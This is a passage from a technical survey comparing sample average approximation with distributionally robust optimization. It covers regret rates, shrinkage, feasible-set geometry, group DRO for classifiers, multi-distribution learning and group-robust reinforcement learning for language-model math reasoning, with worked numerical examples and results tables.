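When the true expected loss is not smooth, the regret of SAA can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/2). Lam writes that Duchi and Namkoong's 2019 work on variance-based regularization gives examples where a chi-squared ball improves this rate to N^(−1).

For example, let z be −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 45%, 10% and 45%, let θ lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be |θ − z| − |z|. The expected loss is 0.1|θ|, so the best decision is 0 and the expected loss has a kink there. SAA picks θ = 1 when more than half of the observations are 1, and θ = −1 when more than half are −1. With N = 100, one of these happens in about 27% of samples and gives a regret of 0.1, so the average regret is about 0.027.

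The loss at θ = 0 is always zero, whereas at θ = 1 its standard deviation is close to 1. A chi-squared ball with τ = 1.645²/100 therefore penalizes θ = 1 but not θ = 0. The robust decision leaves 0 only if at least 59 of the 100 observations are equal to 1, or at least 59 are equal to −1. This happens in about 0.7% of samples, and the average regret is 0.0007. (Subtracting |z| from the loss doesn't change the SAA decision or any regret, but it makes the loss at θ = 0 constant. The result of DRO can depend on such a choice.)

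For a fixed problem of this kind, SAA soon catches up, and with 1,000 observations it makes the wrong choice in only about 0.1% of samples. The difference in rates appears when the problem gets harder as N grows. If the probability of z = 0 is 1/√N, SAA keeps making the wrong choice in roughly 30% of samples, and its regret falls only as N^(−1/2). Lam's theorem doesn't apply here because the expected loss has a kink and because the theorem assumes a fixed problem as N grows.

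The variance penalty helps in this example because the best decision is also the least variable, but it hurts when the best decision is more variable than the alternative. Suppose the choice is between a sure loss of 0 and a gamble whose loss has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. With 100 observations, SAA wrongly picks the sure loss about 16% of the time, for an average regret of 0.016. DRO with the same chi-squared ball does so about 74% of the time, for an average regret of 0.074.

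### Small samples and optimistic decisions

According to *Learning and Decision-Making with Data* (2021), SAA has the smallest possible regret in large samples but is prone to overfitting in small ones. Robustness can then help, because a moderate bias may do less harm than the variance it removes. Anderson and Philpott (2022) gave conditions on the distribution and the ambiguity set under which DRO beats SAA for convex quadratic losses.

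Gotoh and colleagues also consider optimistic decisions, which minimize the best-case rather than the worst-case expected loss over nearby distributions. They work with a penalty on divergence and smooth, strictly convex losses. A small step away from SAA, in either the robust or the optimistic direction, adds bias, which raises the average regret in proportion to the square of the step. The step also changes the variance of the decision and the curvature of the expected loss around it, which changes the average regret in proportion to the step divided by N. For a small enough step the second effect is larger, so one of the two directions beats SAA unless that effect is exactly zero. If the loss is quadratic in θ, the robust direction beats SAA when robustness lowers the variance of the decision, and the optimistic direction does when robustness raises it.

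The best step is of order 1/N and the gain is of order 1/N², as in the shrinkage example. This agrees with Lam's theorem, which rules out gains of order 1/N.

Gotoh and colleagues compared SAA with robust and optimistic decisions on an inventory problem with a price of 10 and a cost of 9. In 90% of cases, demand exceeds 250 by an exponential amount with mean 10. Otherwise, it falls below 250 by an exponential amount with mean 60. Over 5,000 samples of 30 observations, SAA earned an average of 189. Every robust decision earned less, and the best optimistic decision earned 193. These figures must include simulation error, since the best possible order, 250, has an expected reward of only about 191. Robustness lowers the order, and SAA's order already tends to be farther from 250 when it is too low than when it is too high, because demands below 250 are more widely scattered.

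It is difficult to find the right direction from the data. Gotoh and colleagues estimated the best step with the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed data. The estimate had the correct sign in only 49% of data sets with 15 observations, and in 88% with 30 observations. An optimistic decision also increases the variance of the reward, which makes it more sensitive to errors in the estimated distribution. Choosing optimism by mistake therefore slightly lowers the expected reward and makes the decision less robust.

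In tests by Meng and colleagues, Wasserstein DRO beat SAA on new data, and decisions on the line between the SAA decision and the fully robust one kept much of the improvement. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from pulling noisy decisions toward a fixed, cautious one, much as shrinkage pulls the sample mean toward zero.

Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, trained a model to predict costs from observed features and used a robust problem both to train it and to make the final decision. In transportation and portfolio problems, the advantage of this approach over other prediction-based methods was largest with few samples, many decision variables or a misspecified model. The results do not measure an advantage over plain SAA.

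### Many decisions at once

Shrinkage with an estimated factor works when there are several means to estimate, but not when there is only one. Suppose we have ten observations of each of ten independent quantities, all with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The average total regret of SAA is 10 × 0.4 = 4. The James–Stein estimator multiplies all ten sample means by one factor computed from the data, and for normal data with a known standard deviation, its average total regret is 3.19. It works because ten sample means together give a much better estimate of how much to shrink than one does.

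For a fixed number of quantities, this advantage also disappears as N grows. It is about 2.5% with 100 observations and about 0.3% with 1,000. It can persist if the number of decisions grows with the sample, a case Lam's theorem excludes. Lam also lists sparse high-dimensional regression as an exception. A lasso penalty can greatly reduce the error in that setting, and some Wasserstein balls are equivalent to such a penalty.

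James–Stein shrinkage is not itself a form of DRO, and DRO does not always shrink the sample means. With squared Euclidean loss, for example, DRO over a type-2 Wasserstein ball again returns the ten sample means unchanged.

### Side information and a radius that does not shrink

Lam's theorem also requires the amount of robustness to go to zero. A fixed amount usually leaves a permanent bias, so the regret stops falling as data accumulate. In *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lam and Wang work out when a fixed adjustment to the SAA decision can lower the regret by a constant fraction that does not vanish as N grows. They call this a first-order improvement. It requires extra information that satisfies two conditions:

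- The information is correct, so the adjustment averages to zero at the best decision.
- The adjustment is correlated with the error of the SAA decision, so that it can cancel part of that error.

They compare this to control variates, a way of reducing noise in simulations. Suppose each observation of z in the mean example comes with a second measurement x, whose mean is known exactly and whose correlation with z is 0.8. If the sample average of x is above its known mean, the sample average of z is probably too high as well. Subtracting the right multiple of the error in x multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. At N = 100, the average regret falls from 0.04 to 0.014, and this 64% reduction holds at every larger N. If the assumed mean of x is wrong, a fixed correction leaves a bias, and Lam and Wang show that the gain can then be at most of order 1/N².

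Knowing the family of the distribution can help in a similar way. Lam cites work on inventory problems where operational statistics, which are decisions based on a parametric family, beat SAA for every parameter value and sample size.

A chi-squared ball can supply useful information of this kind if the data are symmetric. Consider absolute loss |θ − z| and normal data. SAA returns the sample median, although for symmetric data the sample mean estimates the same point. The sample median has about 1.57 times the variance of the sample mean. With a fixed radius of τ = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.57, the worst-case weights in a large sample become proportional to |zᵢ − θ|, and the robust objective becomes approximately

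$$\sqrt{(1+\tau)\,\frac1N\sum_i(z_i-\theta)^2}.$$

The sample mean minimizes this, so DRO lowers the average regret by 36%. With mean 1, standard deviation 2 and N = 100, the regret falls from 0.0125 to 0.0080.

This case is outside Lam's theorem. By symmetry, the ball does not move the decision on average, so K = 0 and the bias term KᵀHK is zero. If the data are skewed, the mean and the median differ, and a fixed radius moves the decision away from the median even with unlimited data.

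Lam and Wang identify the combinations of loss and noise for which a robust or optimistic chi-squared ball gives a first-order improvement in linear regression. With only an intercept, the problem reduces to estimating a mean or a median. The sign of the correlation between the adjustment and the SAA error then determines whether robustness or optimism helps.

| Distribution of the noise | Squared loss (SAA: mean) | Absolute loss (SAA: median) |
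|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Robust | Robust |
| Normal | Neither | Robust |
| Laplace | Optimistic | Neither |
| Student's t, more than 4 degrees of freedom | Optimistic | Robust |
| Exponential, shifted to mean zero | Neither | Neither |

Robustness gives more weight to observations far from the estimate, which helps when the extremes are informative, as they are for uniform data. With squared loss and Laplace data, which have heavier tails, the extremes mostly add noise, so optimism helps by giving them less weight. The sample mean is already efficient for normal data, and the sample median for Laplace data, so neither adjustment helps in those cases. Someone who does not know the shape of the noise cannot tell from the table whether to be robust, optimistic or neither.

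Lam and Wang also designed adjustments that use correct side information directly. In newsvendor problems where observed features help predict demand, these adjustments significantly reduced cost in 8 of 9 combinations of real data set and base method.

### How the feasible set affects the regret

SAA's regret also depends on the shape of the set of allowed decisions. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (Yang and Yuan, 2026) studies problems with a linear reward θᵀz, where the decision θ must lie in a bounded convex set. SAA chooses the θ that maximizes the reward at the sample mean of z.

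Suppose the data are two-dimensional and normal, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and a true mean close to (1, 0). If the sample mean points in the direction (1, h), then h is the estimation error, which is typically of size 1/√N.

| Set of allowed decisions | Cost of an error h | Average regret of SAA | At N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, \|θ₁\| ≤ 1 and \|θ₂\| ≤ 1 | Up to 2 × the true second mean | 0.34/√N | 0.034 |
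| Disk, θ₁² + θ₂² ≤ 1 | h²/2 | 1/(2N) | 0.005 |
| \|θ₁\|^(4/3) + \|θ₂\|^(4/3) ≤ 1 | 3h⁴/4 | 2.25/N² | 0.0002 |

On the square, the best θ₂ is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of the second mean, so a small error can move the decision from one corner to another. The figure in the table is for the least favorable true mean, (1, 0.75/√N). On the disk, the decision moves smoothly and the regret is quadratic in the error, as in Lam's theorem. The boundary of the third set is more sharply curved at the best decision, so the decision barely responds to small errors.

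Yang and Yuan prove that with normal data SAA has the best possible worst-case rate in all three cases, where the worst case is over true means within a distance of order 1/√N. When the optimal reward is a smooth, curved function of the mean, as it is for the disk, SAA also has the best possible constant once that range of means is wide. This agrees with Lam's theorem, but Lam compares SAA only with methods that reduce to it when s = 0, while Yang and Yuan compare it with every method that uses the data.

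Heavy tails can change this result. Yang and Yuan next allow any true distribution within a Kullback–Leibler distance of order 1/N from a fixed reference distribution. If the reference has Laplace tails and the regret grows like h⁴, the worst-case average regret of SAA is of order N^(−1), while the best possible is of order N^(−2).

A calculation for the third set in the table shows that the loss comes from rare outliers. With Laplace noise of scale 1 and N = 100, moving a probability of 1 in 10,000 on the second coordinate to values around 100 adds only about 0.009 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is less than 1/N, even though such values have probability of about e^(−100) under the Laplace distribution. A sample of 100 contains one of these outliers about 1% of the time. When it does, the second sample mean rises by about 1 and the regret is about 0.4. The outliers therefore add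 about 0.004 to the average regret, which would otherwise be about 0.0009. At N = 1,000, the corresponding change adds about 0.0004 to a regret of about 0.000009, so the added regret grows with the sample size relative to the regret without outliers.

These outliers do not change the limiting normal distribution of the sample mean, so a standard large-sample analysis misses them. They matter because the average regret includes rare samples with very large regret.

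Yang and Yuan truncate extreme values in each coordinate before averaging and then optimize as usual. This restores the N^(−2) rate without knowledge of the reference distribution. The method is not a form of DRO because it doesn't minimize a worst case over their Kullback–Leibler ball, which describes the distributions that may have generated the data.

When the regret is quadratic in the error, SAA keeps its N^(−1) rate under Laplace tails, but tails heavier than exponential can slow it. For example, if the probability of an outcome beyond b falls only like e^(−√b), the bound on the worst-case regret of SAA is of order N^(−1/2).

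### Noisy curvature

SAA can also fail at practical sample sizes in smooth problems with normal noise. Jiang and Pananjady (2026), in *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization*, consider quadratic losses with random curvature. In their simplest example, the loss is ½Aθ² + bθ, where A and b are normal with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. The best decision is θ = 1. SAA chooses −b̄/Ā, a ratio of sample averages, and its average squared error is infinite at every sample size because Ā can be arbitrarily close to zero.

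This matters less as N grows. With four observations, Ā is negative about 2% of the time, and values near zero are a real danger. With 100 observations, Ā would have to be ten standard deviations below its mean to reach zero. The average is still infinite, but SAA works well in practice.

Stochastic gradient descent with averaged iterates has the same large-sample efficiency as SAA, but it can need a very large number of samples to reach it. In a two-dimensional example with moderate noise in the curvature, its errors came close to their predicted distribution only after about a million samples. Jiang and Pananjady designed a gradient method that reduces the noise in its gradient estimates. Once N exceeds a threshold that grows with the curvature noise, the method's average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for quadratic problems. Below roughly that threshold,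 no method can be expected to do well. As with truncation, the improvement comes from better estimation, and the method uses no ambiguity set.

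## Robust training under distribution shift

If future data come from a different distribution than the sample, SAA converges to the best decision for the wrong distribution. Suppose 90% of the training data come from a group with mean 0 and 10% from an equally noisy group with mean 10, and the decision θ is one prediction for everybody, with squared loss. With unlimited data, SAA gives θ = 1. If the model is later used only on the second group, its expected loss exceeds the noise level by 81, and more training data of the same kind do not reduce this. With θ = 5, the expected loss exceeds the noise level by 25 in both groups, and no other prediction has a smaller maximum over the two groups. On the training mixture, though, the excess is 25 for θ = 5 and only 9 for the SAA decision.

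An ambiguity set can help only if it changes the decision, and the earlier examples showed that a Wasserstein ball may leave the decision unchanged. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives another such example, in which a shift harms DRO and SAA equally at any radius below 1.

### Divergence balls and ordinary classifiers

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest worst-case error rate over a divergence ball. They also showed that robust training with a smooth loss often gives an ordinary classifier.

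One such loss is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the model's score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. DRO puts more weight on points with higher losses, and Hu and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. For a Kullback–Leibler penalty with λ = 1, the worst-case weight of a point is proportional to e^ℓ, which is 1 + e^(−m). Multiplying the slope of the logistic loss by this weight gives

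$$-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}\,(1+e^{-m})=-e^{-m},$$

the slope of the exponential loss e^(−m). The robust problem with logistic loss therefore has the same solutions as SAA with exponential loss.

The steeper loss often leads to the same predictions. If an input has the label +1 with probability 80%, the best score is log 4 ≈ 1.39 under the logistic loss and 0.69 under the exponential loss. Both are positive, so both predict +1. Hu and colleagues prove that, with common losses, unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the robust problem always has a solution that makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution. A restricted model can make different predictions because the steeper loss makes it follow outliers more closely. Following outliers does not generally protect it against a shift.

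### Limiting the shift to groups

The adversary in a divergence ball can reweight every data point separately, so it raises the weight of the misclassified ones. Hu and colleagues let the user sort the data into groups and assume only the groups' shares can change. Suppose group A is 90% of the training data and group B is 10%, and the ball is chi-squared with τ = 0.5.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
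|---|---|---|
| Error in group A | 5% | 10% |
| Error in group B | 40% | 10% |
| Ordinary error | 8.5% | 10% |
| Worst case when any point can be reweighted | 28% | 31% |
| Worst case when only group shares can change | 16% | 10% |

Classifier 1 is better if any reweighting is possible, and classifier 2 is better if only the group shares can change. The worst-case shares give group B 31% of the weight.

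Hu and colleagues compared SAA, DRO over individual points and DRO over groups on eight data sets, using linear models and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. They chose the regularization for all three methods by the same cross-validation procedure. Each cell below gives the ordinary error, then the worst-case error over group shares, in percent.

| Data set and groups | SAA | DRO over points | DRO over groups |
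|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Letter, subcategories | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |

On Adult, DRO over groups lowered the worst-case error by 11 points and raised the ordinary error by about 3 points. On Satimage, it raised the ordinary error without improving the worst case. DRO over points did worse than SAA on both measures in two of these three rows. The test used the same groups and radius as training, so the results show how well DRO does when its assumption about the shift is correct.

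### Group DRO

If the shares can change without limit, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimizes the worst group's average loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta,z_i),$$

where n_g is the number of observations in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained large neural networks this way. Their algorithm alternates a gradient step on the model with an update that multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of its loss. It took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

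The experiments used three data sets in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A second sentence containing a word such as "never" usually contradicts the first, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 examples have such a word in a sentence that follows.

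The table gives the accuracy on new data in the worst group, in percent, for SAA and then for group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on squared weights | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Each method tuned separately | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

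With standard regularization, both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, and group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. The strong penalty, 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, kept the networks from fitting every training point, so higher accuracy on one group meant lower accuracy on another. SAA lost accuracy on the rare groups, while group DRO lost a little average accuracy.

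The two middle rows exaggerate the benefit because this much regularization made SAA worse in the rare groups. In the last row, where penalties and training lengths were tuned separately for each method, the gain was 11 to 41 points. But average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI.

The last experiment also tested a simpler method that draws training examples from every group with equal probability. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, so most of the gain on images came from balancing the groups. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below SAA. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights always gives the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the robust problem. When the loss is nonconvex, such weights may not exist.

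Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Models that fit every training point

If a model has zero loss on every training point, its average loss is zero under every reweighting of those points, so it minimizes both the SAA and the group DRO objectives. The two training methods could still reach different models, since many models may fit the data perfectly. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) showed that they often reach the same one.

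Suppose a linear model with three parameters is trained on two points, input (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and input (1, 1, 1) with target −1. The parameter values (1, −1, −1) and (1, −2, 0) both fit the data exactly, as do infinitely many others. Each step of gradient descent on squared loss changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the inputs. The second and third components are equal in both inputs, so if training starts at zero, the second and third parameters stay equal. The only exact fit where they are equal is (1, −1, −1). Weighting the data changes the path and speed of training, but every weighting that reaches zero training error ends at this same point.

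For the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction of the parameters converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin, again whatever the weights, as long as none shrinks to zero. For squared loss, the result extends to neural networks, whose predictions under any such reweighting approach those of SAA as the width grows.

A small amount of regularization does not change this. If the regularized model's average training loss stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unregularized SAA model by at most on the order of √ε. In a test with six images of digits and 784 parameters, SAA, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They still did with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10, which kept the training loss from going to zero. Similarly, on CelebA, group DRO improved on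 SAA only when the model no longer fitted the training data perfectly.

The theory assumes linear or extremely wide models and very long training. It does not explain the Waterbirds result with standard regularization, where both methods fitted every training image but group DRO was still 17 points better in the worst group. Stopping training early also avoids the problem in principle, but Zhai and colleagues cite two large benchmark studies in which robust methods did not significantly improve on SAA even then.

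*FairDropout* (2025) describes a training method that confines memorization to certain neurons. On CelebA, removing these neurons raised worst-group accuracy from about 45% to about 80%.

### Learning from several distributions at once

Group DRO usually works with a fixed data set, but a learner that can request more data from any group can reach the same worst-group error with far fewer samples. The standard model has k unknown distributions and a class of classifiers with VC dimension d. The goal is a classifier whose highest error rate over the k distributions is within ε of the lowest possible.

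Known methods that draw a fixed, equal number of samples from each distribution need on the order of dk/ε² samples in total. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs only (d + k)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. For d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10 million and 110,000. The algorithm treats learning as a game between two players. One fits a classifier to a mixture of the distributions, and the other raises the weight of distributions where the error is high. The algorithm then draws new samples according to these weights.

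*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) explains the saving with an example. Suppose one classifier is perfect on all 100 distributions. Learning its labels takes about 10 samples for 89 of the distributions, 100 samples for ten of them and 1,000 samples for the last one. The learner does not know which distributions need more samples, and samples from one distribution give no information about the others.

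| Plan | Samples |
|---|---|
| 1,000 from each distribution at once | 100,000 |
| 100 from each, then 1,000 from the one still unlearned | 11,000 |
| 10 from each, then 100 from each of the 11 still unlearned, then 1,000 from the last | 3,100 |

Three rounds of sampling are enough in this case. More generally, if a perfect classifier exists, three rounds reduce the term dk/ε to about d√k/ε, and about log k rounds achieve the best rate. Without a perfect classifier, Haghtalab and colleagues reach the best rate in about √k rounds.

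Suppose a perfect classifier exists and plain SAA uses a pooled sample with equal numbers from each of the k distributions. If the average error across the distributions is at most ε/k, then the error on each one is at most ε. Reaching that average takes on the order of dk/ε samples, which matches the lower bound for any method that fixes its sample in advance. A robust objective therefore cannot improve the rate on a fixed sample. Methods that need fewer samples choose where to collect data as they train, which is impossible once the data set is fixed.

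When no classifier is perfect, pooled SAA minimizes the average error, so it can miss the lowest worst-case error however large the sample is. Minimizing the highest of the k sample error rates targets the worst-case error and needs about dk/ε² samples.

The saving also depends on what kind of classifier the algorithm may return. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues returns a randomized classifier, which picks at random among several members of the class. They prove that a method that must return a single member can need on the order of dk/ε² samples, even if it samples adaptively.

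### Training language models

Reinforcement learning for language models generates new training data at every step, so the trainer can focus on particular groups. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped about 14,000 mathematics problems by how often the model had recently solved them. The baseline was GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above that problem's average. One variant gave more weight to groups with high losses. Another weighted the groups equally but varied the number of answers sampled per problem, keeping the overall average at four.

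The table shows percentages for three sizes of the open Qwen3 model. Each cell gives the average accuracy on MATH 500, then the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Reweighted groups | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.62 / 50.74 | 63.20 / 55.68 | 63.98 / 56.14 |
| 4 billion | 72.05 / 56.31 | 75.78 / 63.70 | 75.20 / 62.27 |
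| 8 billion | 73.45 / 62.04 | 76.18 / 67.60 | 77.88 / 67.75 |

Some gains on individual benchmarks were close to zero. Reweighting raised the smallest model's score on the Minerva benchmark from 14.56% to 14.61%, and reallocating answers raised the largest model's score on the AMC competition problems from 66.56% to 66.88%.

These are average scores, which do not show whether the worst group improved. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a smaller study on the MATH benchmark: 33.92% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO over fixed problem classes, and 39.6% with their version, which smooths the loss estimates over time. In the main experiment, much of the extra weight went to problems that the model already solved fairly often, so the gains may come from practicing problems at the right level of difficulty rather than from protecting the worst group. The results are from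 each run's best checkpoint, and a full set of ablations is still missing. The extra bookkeeping also raised the time for one stage of each training step from 0.04 to about 0.4 seconds.

Noisy losses can make group DRO unstable. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate three expert models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. They first applied the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues with the three domains as groups. The domain with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, and on more than half of the ordinary steps the gap between the two highest domain losses was smaller than the noise.

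During the run, the loss on code jumped to about 30 times its usual level within a dozen steps. The weight on code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high to the end, although code was no longer the worst domain. The algorithm multiplies the weights at every step, so a single spike leaves a permanent factor in them.

Group DRO also compares raw losses, which can have different scales. In the example with group means of 0 and 10, suppose the second group's noise variance is 100 higher. Its loss is then at least as high as the first group's for every θ up to 10, so group DRO chooses θ = 10 and ignores the first group. Something similar happened with the three experts when Chen and colleagues used the raw losses. The whole budget eventually went to code, and the instruction-following domain, which had declined most from its own best level, received almost none.

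The repaired method limits the influence of any single observation, recomputes the weights from scratch at each update, and measures each domain's decline from its own best level. It ranked first on most of the six benchmarks, ahead of recent methods that allocate training by learning progress.

### Tuning in recent comparisons

The radius and the amount of regularization strongly affect the results of robust training, so a fair comparison needs the same tuning effort for every method. Recent papers often do not meet this standard. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its group DRO results from earlier papers without retraining the method. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tunes the group-based robust methods by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but it tunes the boosted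 decision trees by average validation loss and uses fixed settings from earlier work for the neural network trained with SAA. Part of any difference in worst-group accuracy may therefore come from how the settings were chosen.

The choice of radius also depends on the validation data. In one experiment of *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (2026), validation selected the smallest available radius for every DRO variant trained on data with imputed values. The paper interprets this as a sign that DRO brought negligible benefit, but the validation data came from the source distribution, where there is no shift and a large radius would be expected to do worse. To choose a radius for a shift, a modeler needs validation data that resemble the shifted distribution, or at least labels for the groups whose shares may change.

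*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that, on small image data sets, group DRO generally corrected a trained model's reliance on misleading features better than retraining only its last layer. Group DRO took longer to converge. On one artificial data set, it raised accuracy on minority examples from almost zero to about half, but reduced accuracy in the majority groups.

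Reweighting groups also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same within each group. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) cites evidence that DRO methods are ineffective against real shifts in tabular data, and studies the case where this relation changes. If the same input has a different label in the new setting, the training data may contain few or no examples of the new relation, and reweighting groups cannot supply them.
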